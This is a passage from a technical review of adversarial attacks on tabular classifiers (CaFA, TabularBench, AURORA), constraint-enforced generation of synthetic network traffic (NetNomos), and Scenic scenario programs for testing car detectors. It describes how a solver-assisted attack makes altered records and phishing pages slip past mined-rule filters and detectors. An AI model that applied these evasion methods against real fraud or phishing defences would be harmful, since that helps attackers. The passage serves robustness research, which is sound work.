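Ben-Tov and colleagues compare two forms of mined rule. One comes from a learning algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. In the version they use, each rule is a list of values s₁, s₂, … with one value for each column, and a row must agree with the list somewhere:

x₁ = s₁ or x₂ = s₂ or … or x_d = s_d

The algorithm starts with a rule for every possible list and deletes each rule that some training row breaks, so the remaining rules hold for the whole training set. But a row breaks a rule only if it differs from the list in every column, so each rule excludes very little. Allowing several values per column would give stronger rules, but the number of candidates would grow exponentially. The algorithm also needs numbers sorted into a few bins (four per column for the bank data described below), so its rules can't detect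 a change within a bin.

The other form is the denial constraint, which names a combination of comparisons that no two rows may show. The bank data describe about 45,000 customers, and the task is to predict who will buy a product. One column holds the number of times the bank contacted the customer before the current campaign, and another holds the outcome of the previous campaign. A denial constraint on two customers x and y could be:

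not (contacts(x) = contacts(y) and outcome(x) ≠ outcome(y))

Taken literally, this is false, because two customers with one earlier contact each may have reacted differently. It becomes useful when y is a suitable real customer. Suppose the bank had never contacted y before, so that y has 0 contacts and the outcome "unknown". The constraint then says:

not (contacts(x) = 0 and outcome(x) ≠ unknown)

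This rule makes sense because a customer whom nobody contacted can't have accepted or refused an offer. If y were a customer who had one contact and bought the product, the same constraint would require everyone with one contact to have bought it. CaFA therefore tries training rows as y and keeps those that give constraints the real data satisfies best.

The mining program accepts a denial constraint even if up to 1% of the training data violates it. Valiant's algorithm tolerates no violations, so a single malformed record can make it delete a good rule.

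### How CaFA alters a record

CaFA first searches for a small change that makes the network give the wrong answer while every column keeps a permitted value. If the altered row breaks a mined rule, CaFA passes it to Z3, an SMT solver, which holds some columns fixed and searches for values for the others that satisfy all the rules. CaFA lets the solver change as few columns as possible, because every further change could make the network answer correctly again. The solver's role is similar to that of a constraint layer, but it is used in an attack and handles rules of any logical form.

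Changing fewer columns also makes an altered record more likely to satisfy the rules, because the original record usually satisfies them and a rule can only break if one of its columns changes. On the phishing data, an early version of the attack changed 5.5 of the 10 columns in its successful rows, and 19% of all its altered rows satisfied the mined rules without help from the solver. A version that kept the number of changes small changed 2.1 columns, and 50% of its rows satisfied the rules.

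### Measuring coverage and strictness

Coverage is easy to measure. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,500 bank records that were not used to mine the rules and counted how many satisfied every rule.

Strictness requires false records. To make them, Ben-Tov and colleagues used four rules that Deutch and Frost had earlier drawn up for the same data:

- If the bank never contacted a customer before, the earlier outcome is "unknown".
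- The earlier outcome is "unknown" exactly when the bank never contacted the customer before.
- Students are single and at most 35 years old.
- Administrators have a secondary education.

A program took each genuine record that satisfied the mined rules and changed a value at random so that the record broke one of the four. Strictness is the share of these altered records that also broke a mined rule.

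The test has weaknesses. The second rule includes the first, so mistakes about earlier contacts count twice. The figure is also an average over the four rules, so the mined rules could score 75% by always catching three kinds of mistake and never the fourth. And some of the damaged records are realistic. Married students of 40 exist, and 0.2% of the bank's own records break the rule about students. All administrators in the data have a secondary education, but a bank customer who is an administrator could well have a university degree.

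The results for four sets of rules were:

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Coverage | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A hundred denial constraints do about as well as 51,000 of Valiant's rules. The 3.5 million rules come from substituting each of 500 real customers for y in each of 7,000 constraints. These rules reject every damaged record, but also six out of seven genuine ones.

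Coverage falls because each rule rejects a few genuine records, and these losses add up. If the 5,000 rules failed independently, 88.3% coverage would mean that each rejects only about one genuine record in 40,000.

### A filter that sees 9,900 real and 100 false records

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the set of 5,000 in most of their experiments because it has the highest F1 score, here the harmonic mean of coverage and strictness. This score gives the two percentages equal weight, although they are not equally important for a filter, since real records usually far outnumber false ones.

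Suppose 10,000 records arrive, of which 9,900 are real and 100 are false, and the false ones resemble the damaged records in the test. The 5,000 denial constraints would stop 75 of the false records and 1,158 (11.7%) of the real ones, so only 6.1% of the 1,233 stopped records would be false.

| Rules | Real records stopped | False records stopped | Share of stopped records that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
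| 51,000 of Valiant's | 89 | 8 | 8.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 1,158 | 75 | 6.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 8,474 | 100 | 1.2% |

Valiant's rules miss 92 of the 100 false records, yet their alarms are the most reliable of the three. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule:

odds that a stopped record is false = odds before the check × strictness / (1 − coverage)

Before the check, the odds that a record is altered are 1 to 99. For half of the alarms to be right, strictness would have to be 99 times the share of real records that the filter stops. At a strictness of 75.1%, this requires a coverage of 99.24%, far above the 88.3% in the first table.

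The 5,000 constraints let through 8,742 real records and 25 false ones, so the share of false records falls from 1% before filtering to 0.28% among those that pass. With the 3.5 million constraints, no false records pass, but only 1,426 of the 9,900 real ones do.

### An attacker who knows the rules

All these figures assume that whoever made the false records damaged them at random. An attacker who knows the rules can reduce the filter's strictness to zero by running the solver first and submitting only rows that satisfy the rules, like the fraudster who puts the hospital dates in order.

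On the bank data, when CaFA made few changes and did not use the 5,000 mined constraints, 16.2% of its altered records satisfied them anyway. With the solver, 66.4% did. For the remaining third, the solver found no solution within CaFA's limits on the number and size of changes, and a real attacker would not submit those records. The share of records that both satisfied the constraints and were misclassified by the network rose from 16.0% to 27.3%.

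CaFA assumes that the attacker knows the network and has sample data from which to mine rules. A defender could try to keep the rules secret, but an attacker who mines similar data will probably find similar rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest adding columns computed from the others by a formula too complicated for a mining program to express as a denial constraint. This would help only until the attacker learned the formula. They also suspect that the solver leaves statistical traces, such as many columns with very small changes, but they did not test this. An attacker who knew of such a detector could try to avoid those traces, as also happens with detectors of adversarial images.

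### Eleven phishing pages

An altered row can satisfy the mined rules without corresponding to a real page. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by hand on 11 recent phishing pages from a public archive. They turned each page into a row and altered the row with several versions of the attack. Then they tried to change the page's address and code so that it would produce the altered row.

At best, this worked for six of the 11 pages (about 55%), which then evaded the detector. An older attack with Valiant's rules produced fewer rows that the researchers could turn into pages. But CaFA did no better with the mined denial constraints than without them, as long as it kept the number of changed columns small. Eleven pages are too few to detect a modest difference, but the researchers also traced the result to the mining program. It had found coarse connections, for example that an address can't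 contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones between the shares of different kinds of link.

The form of the rules partly explains this. To save time, the mining program only compared a column with the same column in another row. When y is a particular page, each comparison limits one column, and a rule about two shares cuts a rectangle out of the feature space. A rule could forbid pages with more than 60% empty links and more than 40% links to other sites. A row with 55% and 50% passes this rule, although the shares add up to 105%. Other rectangles can exclude that row, but any finite number of them leaves gaps along the line where the sum is 100%. A single linear inequality could set this limit exactly.

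Even that inequality has exceptions. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote rules for the phishing data by hand, and their rule that these two shares add up to at most 100% held for 99.9% of the rows. The other 0.1% may break it because of an error in the program that counted the links.

### Do rules make a model more robust?

A rule that attackers must obey limits their options, so it can never make the best possible attack more successful. Researchers disagree about how much such rules protect a model. In a 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues attacked a phishing detector under Valiant's rules. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, at most 60% of the altered rows both satisfied the rules and deceived the detector, and Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that such rules make models considerably more robust.

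With the same kind of rules on the same data, CaFA succeeded for 87.6% of the rows. It reached 87.8% on the bank data and 83.2% on census data, where the task is to predict a person's income. Ben-Tov and colleagues credit the way their attack adapts its changes to the scale of each column and lets the solver alter as few columns as possible.

The comparison is not exact, because the earlier study's code was not public. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt one of its attacks, they reached only 32.4%, well below the published 60%, so their version must differ from the original. The 87.6% for their own attack doesn't depend on the rebuilt one. Every altered row that fools the network is a counterexample to the claim that the network is right on all rows near the original that satisfy the rules. A failed attack doesn't prove that claim, because a better attack might succeed. A weak attack can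 therefore make a vulnerable model look robust, and an attack's success rate is only a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is.

Stricter rules make the attack harder. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded for about 78% of the records under a set of denial constraints with an F1 score of 13%, and for about 30% under a set with a score of 80%. This suggests that Valiant's rules gave little protection because they exclude so little. The true risk may differ from 30%, however, because the stricter rules also reject more than a tenth of genuine records, so some of the altered records they ruled out may have been realistic. Some of the altered records counted as successes may also describe customers who could not exist.

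### What happens when an attack ignores the rules

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) avoid the uncertainties of mining by using rules that follow from the column definitions. For example, the host name in a web address can't be longer than the whole address. Their benchmark, TabularBench, contains more than 200 trained models and covers credit applications, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and intensive-care patients, with 7 to 360 rules for each. If an attack produces a row that breaks a rule, the benchmark counts the attack as failed for that row.

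The benchmark tested each model with two attacks, one that ignores the rules and one that tries to satisfy them. Before any attack, one network correctly recognized 69.5% of the bad loans in the credit data. The figure was still 69.5% under the attack that ignores the rules, but fell to 7.9% under the other. The first result was not evidence of robustness, because the benchmark had discarded the altered rows for breaking the rules.

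Ignoring the rules can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. These are the shares of phishing addresses that two networks, RLN and STG, still recognized after ordinary training:

| Network | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that respects the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |

Anyone who tested only with the attack that ignores the rules would pick RLN, which is almost useless against the attack that obeys them. Across the models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's results against the two attacks.

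Training a network on both altered and genuine rows helps a great deal in some cases. For the credit network, it raised the share of bad loans recognized under the rule-abiding attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. This result, too, comes from one combination of attacks, and it doesn't prove that the network would classify every altered application correctly.

### Which rules evaluations check

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three kinds of rule that an altered record must follow to be feasible. Some columns, such as date of birth, can't change. Each column has a format. Columns can also depend on each other. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. TabularBench checks all three kinds of rule. In its credit data, for instance, the attack may not change the 19 columns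 that the lender controls.

The review also requires that the change not alter the correct answer, which no such rule captures. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes one column and can leave a valid record, but the model may be right to refuse the loan afterwards. This problem hardly arises for phishing pages, because a page that still steals passwords is still a phishing page. It does arise for the bank data, because nobody knows whether the altered customer would have bought the product.

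Recent papers vary in how much of this they check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with an older family of models and uses CaFA for its tests on tables because it "ensures input validity". That is accurate if "valid" means satisfying the rules in use, but the 11 phishing pages show that a row can satisfy those rules and still be far from one that someone could produce.

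*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that checks much less. Networks and similar models often receive a category as a group of columns, with a 1 in the column for the category that applies and a 0 in each of the others. AURORA treats a row as invalid only if it breaks this format. It also gives less weight to rows that are far from the original.

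Even this simple check can expose an attack that produces invalid records. Silva and colleagues tested a model that detects network intrusions from four features of each connection. An attack developed for images changed the model's answer for 81.8% of the records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold 0 or 1. After AURORA's adjustment for unrealistic rows, its success rate was 0.12%. A version of the attack that restores the proper format at the end changed the answer for 42.9% of the records, and a method designed for tables changed it for 89.2%.

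AURORA summarizes such results as a robustness score from 0 to 100. Its worst-case score counts only the most effective attacks. On this measure, the model scored 73 against attacks that did not follow the format and 13 against attacks that did. As with TabularBench, testing with an unsuitable attack made a vulnerable model look safe.

Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between columns to future work. Two of the four columns in their test are the protocol and the connection state. Resets occur in TCP, which sets up a connection before sending data, but not in UDP, which sends data without one. A record that combines UDP with the state "reset" would still pass AURORA's check, because each column on its own holds a permitted category.

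## Synthetic network traffic with a solver inside the generator

Synthetic traffic, which network engineers use to test software without exposing real users' records, can also contain UDP records with features that only TCP can have. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) report in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* that NetShare, a GAN built for network traffic, produces UDP packets with TCP flags, the one-bit marks that two computers use to open, acknowledge and close a TCP connection.

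NetDiffusion, a diffusion model that generates packets, corrects its output after generation with hand-written rules but still gets TCP's opening handshake wrong. In a real handshake, the first computer sends a packet marked SYN, the second replies with SYN and ACK, and the first answers with ACK. Each reply must also contain the other side's sequence number plus one. When NetDiffusion's correction step can't enforce a rule within a few iterations, it keeps the model's original output.

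Zoom2Net instead fills in missing measurements, a task called imputation. Data centres often record traffic only as totals over 50 milliseconds, and Zoom2Net estimates how many bytes arrived in each millisecond. It uses four hand-written rules, first as a penalty during training and then in a correction step. Even so, it sometimes estimates fewer incoming bytes than the number of retransmitted bytes in the same interval, which is impossible because the retransmitted bytes are part of the incoming ones.

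Hè and colleagues propose NetNomos, a system that mines rules from real traffic. A large language model or a person then discards the meaningless rules, and an SMT solver enforces the rest while the generator produces its output.

### Mining rules as a covering problem

The rules can contain comparisons, sums, maxima, "and", "or" and "if … then", and they can relate several packets or time intervals. First-order logic, which also allows statements about "every" and "some" object, can express nearly all of them, but no algorithm can learn arbitrary first-order rules. NetNomos therefore restricts "every" and "some" to finite sets. For example, "some interval carries at least 5 units" becomes "interval 1 carries at least 5 units, or interval 2 does, …", so the miner only has to combine simple statements.

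Suppose the data hold three records: a TCP record with flags, a UDP record without flags, and a record without flags from ICMP, the protocol for error messages. The statement "the protocol is TCP" is true of the first record, and "there are no flags" is true of the other two. Together they cover all the data, so the miner can join them into a rule:

protocol = TCP or flags = none

In other words, only TCP traffic has flags. More generally, let E(c) be the set of records for which a statement c is true, and D the whole data set. Then

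"c₁ or c₂ or … or cₖ" holds throughout the data exactly when E(c₁) ∪ E(c₂) ∪ … ∪ E(cₖ) = D

Adding "the record has more than 100 bytes" to the rule above would leave it true but make it weaker, because a UDP record with flags could pass by being long. NetNomos therefore looks for minimal sets, where removing any statement would leave some record uncovered. This is called the minimal hitting set problem, because the set must "hit" each record with at least one statement that is true of it.

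To test the miner, Hè and colleagues translated rules from protocol standards and earlier papers into logic. They had 72 rules for CIDDS, a set of connection records from an enterprise network, and 33 for packets from Netflix video streams. Another 32 described packets from MAWI, an archive of traffic on a trans-Pacific link, and 10 described measurements from Meta's data centres. They counted a rule as found if it followed logically from the mined rules.

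After 24 hours, NetNomos had found all the rules for CIDDS and Meta, but had missed two for Netflix and six for MAWI. Its language can express these rules, but they are long, and the search didn't reach them. FastDC, which mines denial constraints, found 89% of the rules for CIDDS. On the two packet collections, where many rules connect several packets, no method with a more limited language found more than 19% of the rules.

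DuoAI, a method for inferring properties of distributed protocols, can express the same rules as NetNomos but searches more slowly. It found at most 60% of the rules for any data set in 24 hours, whereas NetNomos found more than 75% for each of the four data sets within 12 hours. Hè and colleagues report an advantage of 1.6 to 6.5 times, largest on the packet collections.

### A language model that can only choose

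The miner found 1,203 rules for CIDDS and 50,989 for MAWI. Many are coincidences in the data or are uninformative, such as "if the source port is 80, it is not 433". Hè and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, access to protocol standards and asked it to pick the rules that reflect real network behaviour. Zhao and colleagues had a language model propose rules for tables and a program test them. In NetNomos, the program proposes the rules and the language model selects among them, so the model can't introduce a rule that the data contradict.

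The language model that filters the rules can still keep a bad rule or discard a good one. To measure how often this happens, Hè and colleagues made meaningless rules by swapping the conclusions of genuine if-then rules and keeping the results that still fitted the data. When the model had the standards to consult, at least 98.1% of the rules it kept were meaningful, and it kept at most 0.73% of the meaningless ones. But it also discarded about a quarter or more of the meaningful rules, which the solver therefore won't enforce. Hè and colleagues regard this caution as useful, because enforcing thousands of rules would slow down the solver, and they expect better language models to discard fewer meaningful rules.

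The low error rate may not hold for rules that come straight from the miner. On MAWI, the filter kept 6,130 of the 50,989 mined rules. If nearly all of the mined rules were meaningless, an error rate of 0.73% would have let only about 370 through. So either the miner found thousands of meaningful rules beyond the 32 in the benchmark, or the filter makes more mistakes on mined rules than on the artificial ones, and the evaluation doesn't show which.

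### Removing dead ends before each token

The generator is a language model that writes each record as text, one token at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2025) describes the solver's role. In the paper's system, each token is a single character, so the model writes numbers digit by digit.

Take an imputation task with four intervals. A link can carry at most 10 units of traffic in each interval, and the total for all four was 12. The network also reported congestion, which only occurs when some interval uses at least half of the link's capacity. The rules are:

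0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 10 for every interval i

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 12

if there was congestion, max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ≥ 5

Suppose the model has generated 3 and 2 as the first two values. The last two must add up to 7, so x₄ = 7 − x₃. Neither 3 nor 2 is large enough to explain the congestion, so x₃ or x₄ must be at least 5. x₄ is at least 5 only when x₃ is at most 2. The third value can therefore be 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 or 7, but not 3 or 4.

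A simpler filter that only removed tokens that break a rule immediately would accept a 3 here, because the sequence 3, 2, 3 doesn't break any rule yet. But the last value would then have to be 4 to reach the total, so no interval would reach 5. The solver avoids this dead end by keeping a token only if at least one way of finishing the record obeys every rule.

The model then chooses among the remaining tokens. If it gave 4 a probability of 40%, and 5 and 6 a probability of 30% each, then removing the 4 leaves 5 and 6 with 50% each. If it picks 5, the last value has to be 2. The same procedure applies to the digits within a number. If the model begins the first value with the digit 1, it can end the number there or continue with a 0, but any other digit would make the value exceed the link's capacity.

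Correcting the record afterwards is less satisfactory, because the solver has no information about what real traffic looks like. If the model had written 3, 2, 4, 3 without the solver, the solver could repair the record by raising the 4 to 5 and lowering any one of the other values by 1. This gives three valid records, all equally close to the original, and the solver would have to pick one arbitrarily. When the solver is used during generation, the language model makes this choice using probabilities it learned from real data.

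The guarantee has a short proof. If the rules and the given measurements are compatible, at least one valid record exists at the start. Every token that the solver keeps leaves at least one valid way to finish, so this remains true at each step. When the model stops, nothing is left to add, so the record itself must be valid. Like the proof for the constraint layer, this one holds for any neural network weights, but it requires measurements that are compatible with the rules. If measurements from a real network showed congestion with a total of only 4 units, no four values could satisfy the rules, and the system could not impute anything.

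### Violations, fidelity and running time

Hè and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because they wanted any improvement to come from the rules and not from the strength of the model. They trained it once, to generate traffic, and then used the same model for imputation and forecasting by changing only the rules. For the first task, each generator produced 10,000 samples. These are the rates at which they broke the benchmark rules (a dash means that Hè and colleagues did not report a figure):

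| Data | GPT-2 alone | NetShare | NetDiffusion | NetNomos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDDS | 15.3% | 49.5% | – | 0% |
| Netflix | 57.7% | 20.7% | 48.6% | 0% |
| MAWI | 12.4% | 46.5% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Meta | 38.1% | – | – | 0% |

These percentages are probably shares of rules broken, not of invalid records. On the Meta data, every generator's percentage is a multiple of 1/21, and GPT-2's 38.1% is 8/21. That would make sense if Hè and colleagues had checked 21 rules and GPT-2 had broken eight of them at least once. The benchmark for Meta has only ten rules, so it's unclear which 21 these were. If the percentages do count rules, a single bad record among 10,000 is enough for a rule to count as broken, so the high percentages for other generators don't measure how much of their traffic was invalid. Whether the percentages count rules or records, zero means that no record broke any of the rules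 checked.

Hè and Apostolaki report similar figures for imputation. The violation rate was 18.2% for GPT-2 alone, more than 7% for Zoom2Net, and zero for GPT-2 with the solver. When the solver enforced only Zoom2Net's four hand-written rules, the rate was about the same as Zoom2Net's, so the improvement came from having more rules. The published paper reports that the solver enforced 716 mined rules. However, an earlier draft gives identical percentages with only 55 rules, and GPT-2's rate matches 10/55 (18.18%), so the comparison may have used only the 55 rules.

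Obeying the rules did not make the traffic less similar to real traffic. Hè and colleagues compared real and synthetic data with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and the earth mover's distance, which also accounts for how far apart the values are. NetNomos scored on average 1.94 times lower than the other generators on the first and 27.9 times lower on the second. But Hè and colleagues computed both measures one field at a time, and Upreti and Belle showed with hospital stays that each column can look right while the relation between columns is badly wrong.

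The imputation results are more informative because they include features that depend on the order of the values, such as the length and height of traffic bursts. With the mined rules, GPT-2 did better than Zoom2Net on every burst measure but one of the six, the position of the burst, for which Zoom2Net has a special rule. GPT-2 also did worse on the measure of how closely traffic in one millisecond resembles traffic in later ones. In forecasting, the rules improved GPT-2's scores by 15% to 43%, so that it matched a network designed for the task but did not beat every competitor.

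The solver roughly quadrupled the running time in Hè and Apostolaki's test. GPT-2 alone took 1.24 hours to impute 30,000 samples, or about 0.15 seconds each. With the solver it took 5.02 hours, or 0.6 seconds each. The four hand-written rules took slightly longer than the mined set, so most of the extra time seems to come from calling the solver at all. Rejection sampling took more than two days. Hè and Apostolaki write that the overhead makes large-scale deployment impractical for now, and suggest building solvers that work directly on tokens.

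### Rules that NetNomos never learned

The guarantee covers only the rules that reach the solver. GPT-2 may have learned to follow other rules, but the solver doesn't enforce them. This probably explains the 0.3% on MAWI, where the miner had missed six of the 32 benchmark rules.

NetNomos also can't, even in principle, learn a protocol-standard rule that involves an unrecorded field, because it can only connect quantities that the data contain. Hè and colleagues accept this limit, pointing out that a generator trained on the same data doesn't produce that field either. They add that mining finds interactions between protocols that the standards leave out, because each standard describes only one protocol.

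Mining finds far more rules than people have written down. *Learning Constraints Directly from Network Data* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025), an earlier version of the work, mined 3,582 rules from Meta's measurements in 1.3 hours. The four rules behind Zoom2Net were among them, and Zoom2Net's output broke 184 of the others. However, this version had no language model to filter the rules, so some of the 184 may be coincidences that Zoom2Net's output need not satisfy.

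### True of the sample, false of the network

In the CIDDS data, every DNS query, which asks for the numerical address behind a name such as a website's, goes to an outside server over UDP. The queries go outside because the company had no DNS server of its own. In a company that had one, queries could go to that server instead, and DNS can also run over TCP. A generator that must follow the CIDDS pattern will never produce internal queries or queries over TCP, so testing a new firewall on its traffic would not show how the firewall handles them.

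One of the benchmark rules for Meta has a similar weakness. It requires congestion or retransmissions whenever more than 26,700 connections are open. This threshold is the 90th percentile of the collected data, and a network with faster links could handle more connections without congestion or retransmissions.

Hè and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not hold for other data sets, but want to keep them because they describe how one network normally behaves. So the instructions for the language model list "deployment patterns" as a legitimate source of rules. Someone with a different network can mine new rules and swap them in without retraining the generator.

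A rule can also be false of the network it came from, if the exceptions are rare. The earlier version of NetNomos learned from a small selection of records, chosen to include unusual values, and then tested each rule on 1,000 records drawn at random from the full data. If a rule were false for more than 0.3% of the records, the chance of seeing no exception among 1,000 would be below

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

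A rule that passes therefore has at least 99.7% coverage, with 95% confidence. This holds for each rule separately, not for thousands of rules together, and does not extend to traffic from outside the data set.

Hè and colleagues tested whether the rules hold from one day to another by mining them from Monday's normal traffic in a public collection and applying them to Friday's traffic. Friday's normal traffic broke almost none of the rules, while attack traffic broke clearly more. The usual statistical distances did not separate the two as reliably, because normal traffic also changes from day to day. This is good evidence that the rules still hold after a few days on one network. However, the attackers in the collection had no reason to obey the rules, unlike an attacker who uses CaFA.

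### Valid records with the wrong probabilities

The solver can change how often each valid record appears. In the example with four intervals, suppose that each value is one token and that the model without rules gives every value from 0 to 10 the same probability at every position. All sequences are then equally likely, and 404 of them obey the rules. A generator that kept the model's relative probabilities would produce each of these 404 equally often. Since 81 of them start with 0 and 6 start with 10, those first values should appear in 20.0% and 1.5% of the records. With the solver, each appears in 9.1% of the records, because all eleven first values can lead to a valid record, so the solver allows them all and the model picks them equally often.

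*AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on the same problem in generated program code, contains a formula for the size of the effect. In the notation used here, *AdapTrack* shows that

probability with masking = original probability / (a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)

where aᵢ is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at step i. The records 10, 2, 0, 0 and 3, 2, 7, 0 had the same original probability. After 10, the solver leaves only three choices for the second value and one for the third. After 3, it leaves ten choices and then six. The first record therefore ends up 20 times as likely as the second.

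The exact correction is known. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves, the probability of a next token v should be

p(v | text so far) × h(text so far, then v) / h(text so far)

where h is the probability that the model, if it continued on its own, would finish with a valid record. The solver only determines whether h is zero. Computing its value means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as "generally impractical". Researchers have developed cheaper approximations, such as the one in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), for text that has to follow a grammar.

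Hè and colleagues call their method minimally invasive because it doesn't change the model's valid choices. Their evidence that it preserves the distribution is the field-by-field comparison with real data. They say that rejection sampling, by contrast, distorts the distribution. This seems to contradict *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), which defines distortion as a departure from what rejection sampling would produce. Rejection sampling preserves the relative probabilities of all valid records, so by that definition it causes no distortion.

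The two claims are compatible because they refer to different targets. Suppose half of all real records are TCP and half are UDP, and that the model reproduces these shares but wrongly adds flags to half of its UDP records. Rejection sampling discards those faulty records, so two thirds of the remaining records are TCP. A solver that only prevents the flags keeps each share at one half. Token-by-token enforcement departs from the model's own distribution here, but it comes closer to the real one because the model started these records correctly and made its mistake near the end. When an early choice leaves very few valid ways to finish, as with the first value of 10, enforcement makes rare records too common.

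How much this matters depends on how often the model would break the rules on its own. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the change at a single step as log(1/a), with a defined as above. The change is zero if the model gives no probability to forbidden tokens. The formula therefore predicts less distortion for a model that has learned the rules well than for GPT-2, which broke many of them when used alone.

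## Driving scenes described by programs

A rule about a network traffic record can refer to named fields, such as its protocol or number of bytes, but a photograph of a street has only pixels. One of the neural networks discussed below takes images of 1,248 by 384 pixels, or about 1.4 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a rule about those numbers that street photographs satisfy and other images break. The street itself is easier to describe. A person can describe a scene with two cars in twelve values: the time of day, the weather, and each car's model, colour, heading and two position coordinates.

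Researchers call the set of all such descriptions the semantic space and the set of all possible images the pixel space. They write the specification in semantic space and use a simulator, a program that draws a virtual world, to turn each scene into an image. The rule that cars must not overlap then becomes a simple condition on positions and sizes. Changes in semantic space are also more natural than small amounts of pixel noise added to a test image. Changing the time from noon to dusk alters almost every pixel, but the image still shows a plausible street.

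### A scenario in three lines

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language of the same name for writing such specifications. Each program describes a scenario, which is a probability distribution over scenes. For example:

ego = Car on road

van = Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 15)

require not (van in intersection)

The name "ego" marks the car that carries the camera. Scenic places it at a random point on the road and points it in the direction of traffic unless the program specifies another direction. The second line puts another car 5 to 15 metres ahead, with every distance in this range equally likely. The third line excludes scenes in which that car is in an intersection. Scenic also automatically requires that every object lies inside the permitted area (here the road), that no two objects overlap, and that every object is visible from the ego car.

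Scenic draws scenes by rejection sampling, discarding any that break a requirement. This method was unworkable for the house sales described earlier, but the programs that Fremont and colleagues tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. The sampler also rules out some positions in advance. For example, it draws the centre of a car only from a strip narrower than the road, because a car centred too close to the edge would stick out over it. Such shortcuts remove only scenes that would have been rejected anyway, and they could cut the number of attempts to a third or less.

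Every scene the sampler outputs is valid, but this guarantee covers only the scene. The simulator renders the image afterwards, and no requirement applies to the pixels.

A three-line program is also short enough to check by eye, as Wing suggests a first specification should be. Nobody could check thousands of mined rules that way.

### Control improvisation

Scenic accepts soft requirements too. A user can ask, for example, that the second car be able to see the ego car in at least half of the scenes. The general theory of such generators is control improvisation, which Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, developed for tasks as different as improvising jazz melodies and testing software with random inputs. Let I be the set of outputs that satisfy the hard constraint, and let A be the part of I that also satisfies the soft constraint. The user chooses three numbers,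 ε, λ and ρ, and the generator's output w must meet three conditions:

P(w is in I) = 1

P(w is in A) ≥ 1 − ε

λ ≤ P(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I

Suppose the generator must produce variations of the string 001. The hard constraint is that a variation has three digits, each 0 or 1, with no two 1s in a row. Five strings satisfy it: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint is that a variation differs from 001 in at most one digit, which leaves 000, 001 and 101.

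If ε is 0, the generator may produce only the three similar strings. When ρ is 1/4, each can have a probability of at most 1/4, so their probabilities add up to at most 3/4 rather than the required 1, and no such generator exists. Raising ε to 1/4 allows a generator that gives the three similar strings a probability of 1/4 each and the other two 1/8 each. This works for any λ up to 1/8.

In general, as Fremont and colleagues prove, a suitable generator exists exactly when the sizes of the two sets satisfy

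1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ

(1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|

|I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

With λ = 1/8 in the example, the last condition reads 5 − 3 ≤ 2, so it only just holds.

If λ is above zero, every valid output can occur. Scenic replaces the limits λ and ρ with a more detailed requirement, because the program sets how likely each scene is.

### Finding the gaps in a car detector

Fremont and colleagues tested Scenic on squeezeDet, a network that draws a box around each car in an image, using the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator. They trained the network on 4,000 images from general scenarios with one to four cars. On new images of the same kind, 83.1% of its boxes matched a car (its precision), and it found 92.6% of the cars. When they narrowed the scenarios to particular conditions, precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain.

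A second experiment started from 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own drivers roam. A network trained on these had a precision of 62.8% when one car partly hid another. Fremont and colleagues wrote a short program for such scenes and replaced 250 of the training images with its output. Precision on overlapping cars rose to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and precision on ordinary scenes stayed about the same (72.9% before, 73.1% after).

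The third experiment began with an image of one car that the network detected as three. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest. Precision was 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied but only 50.5% when the background varied, so the background was not the main cause of the error. Further variations suggested that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera. Replacing a tenth of the general training set with scenes of close cars raised precision on general scenes from 82.9% to 87.4%, while the share of cars found fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Adding cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the original image instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

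All the test images came from the game, so the experiments show that a scenario program can find and repair weaknesses in how a network handles one simulator's images. The experiments don't show how much the network would improve on photographs.

### An aircraft and its shadow

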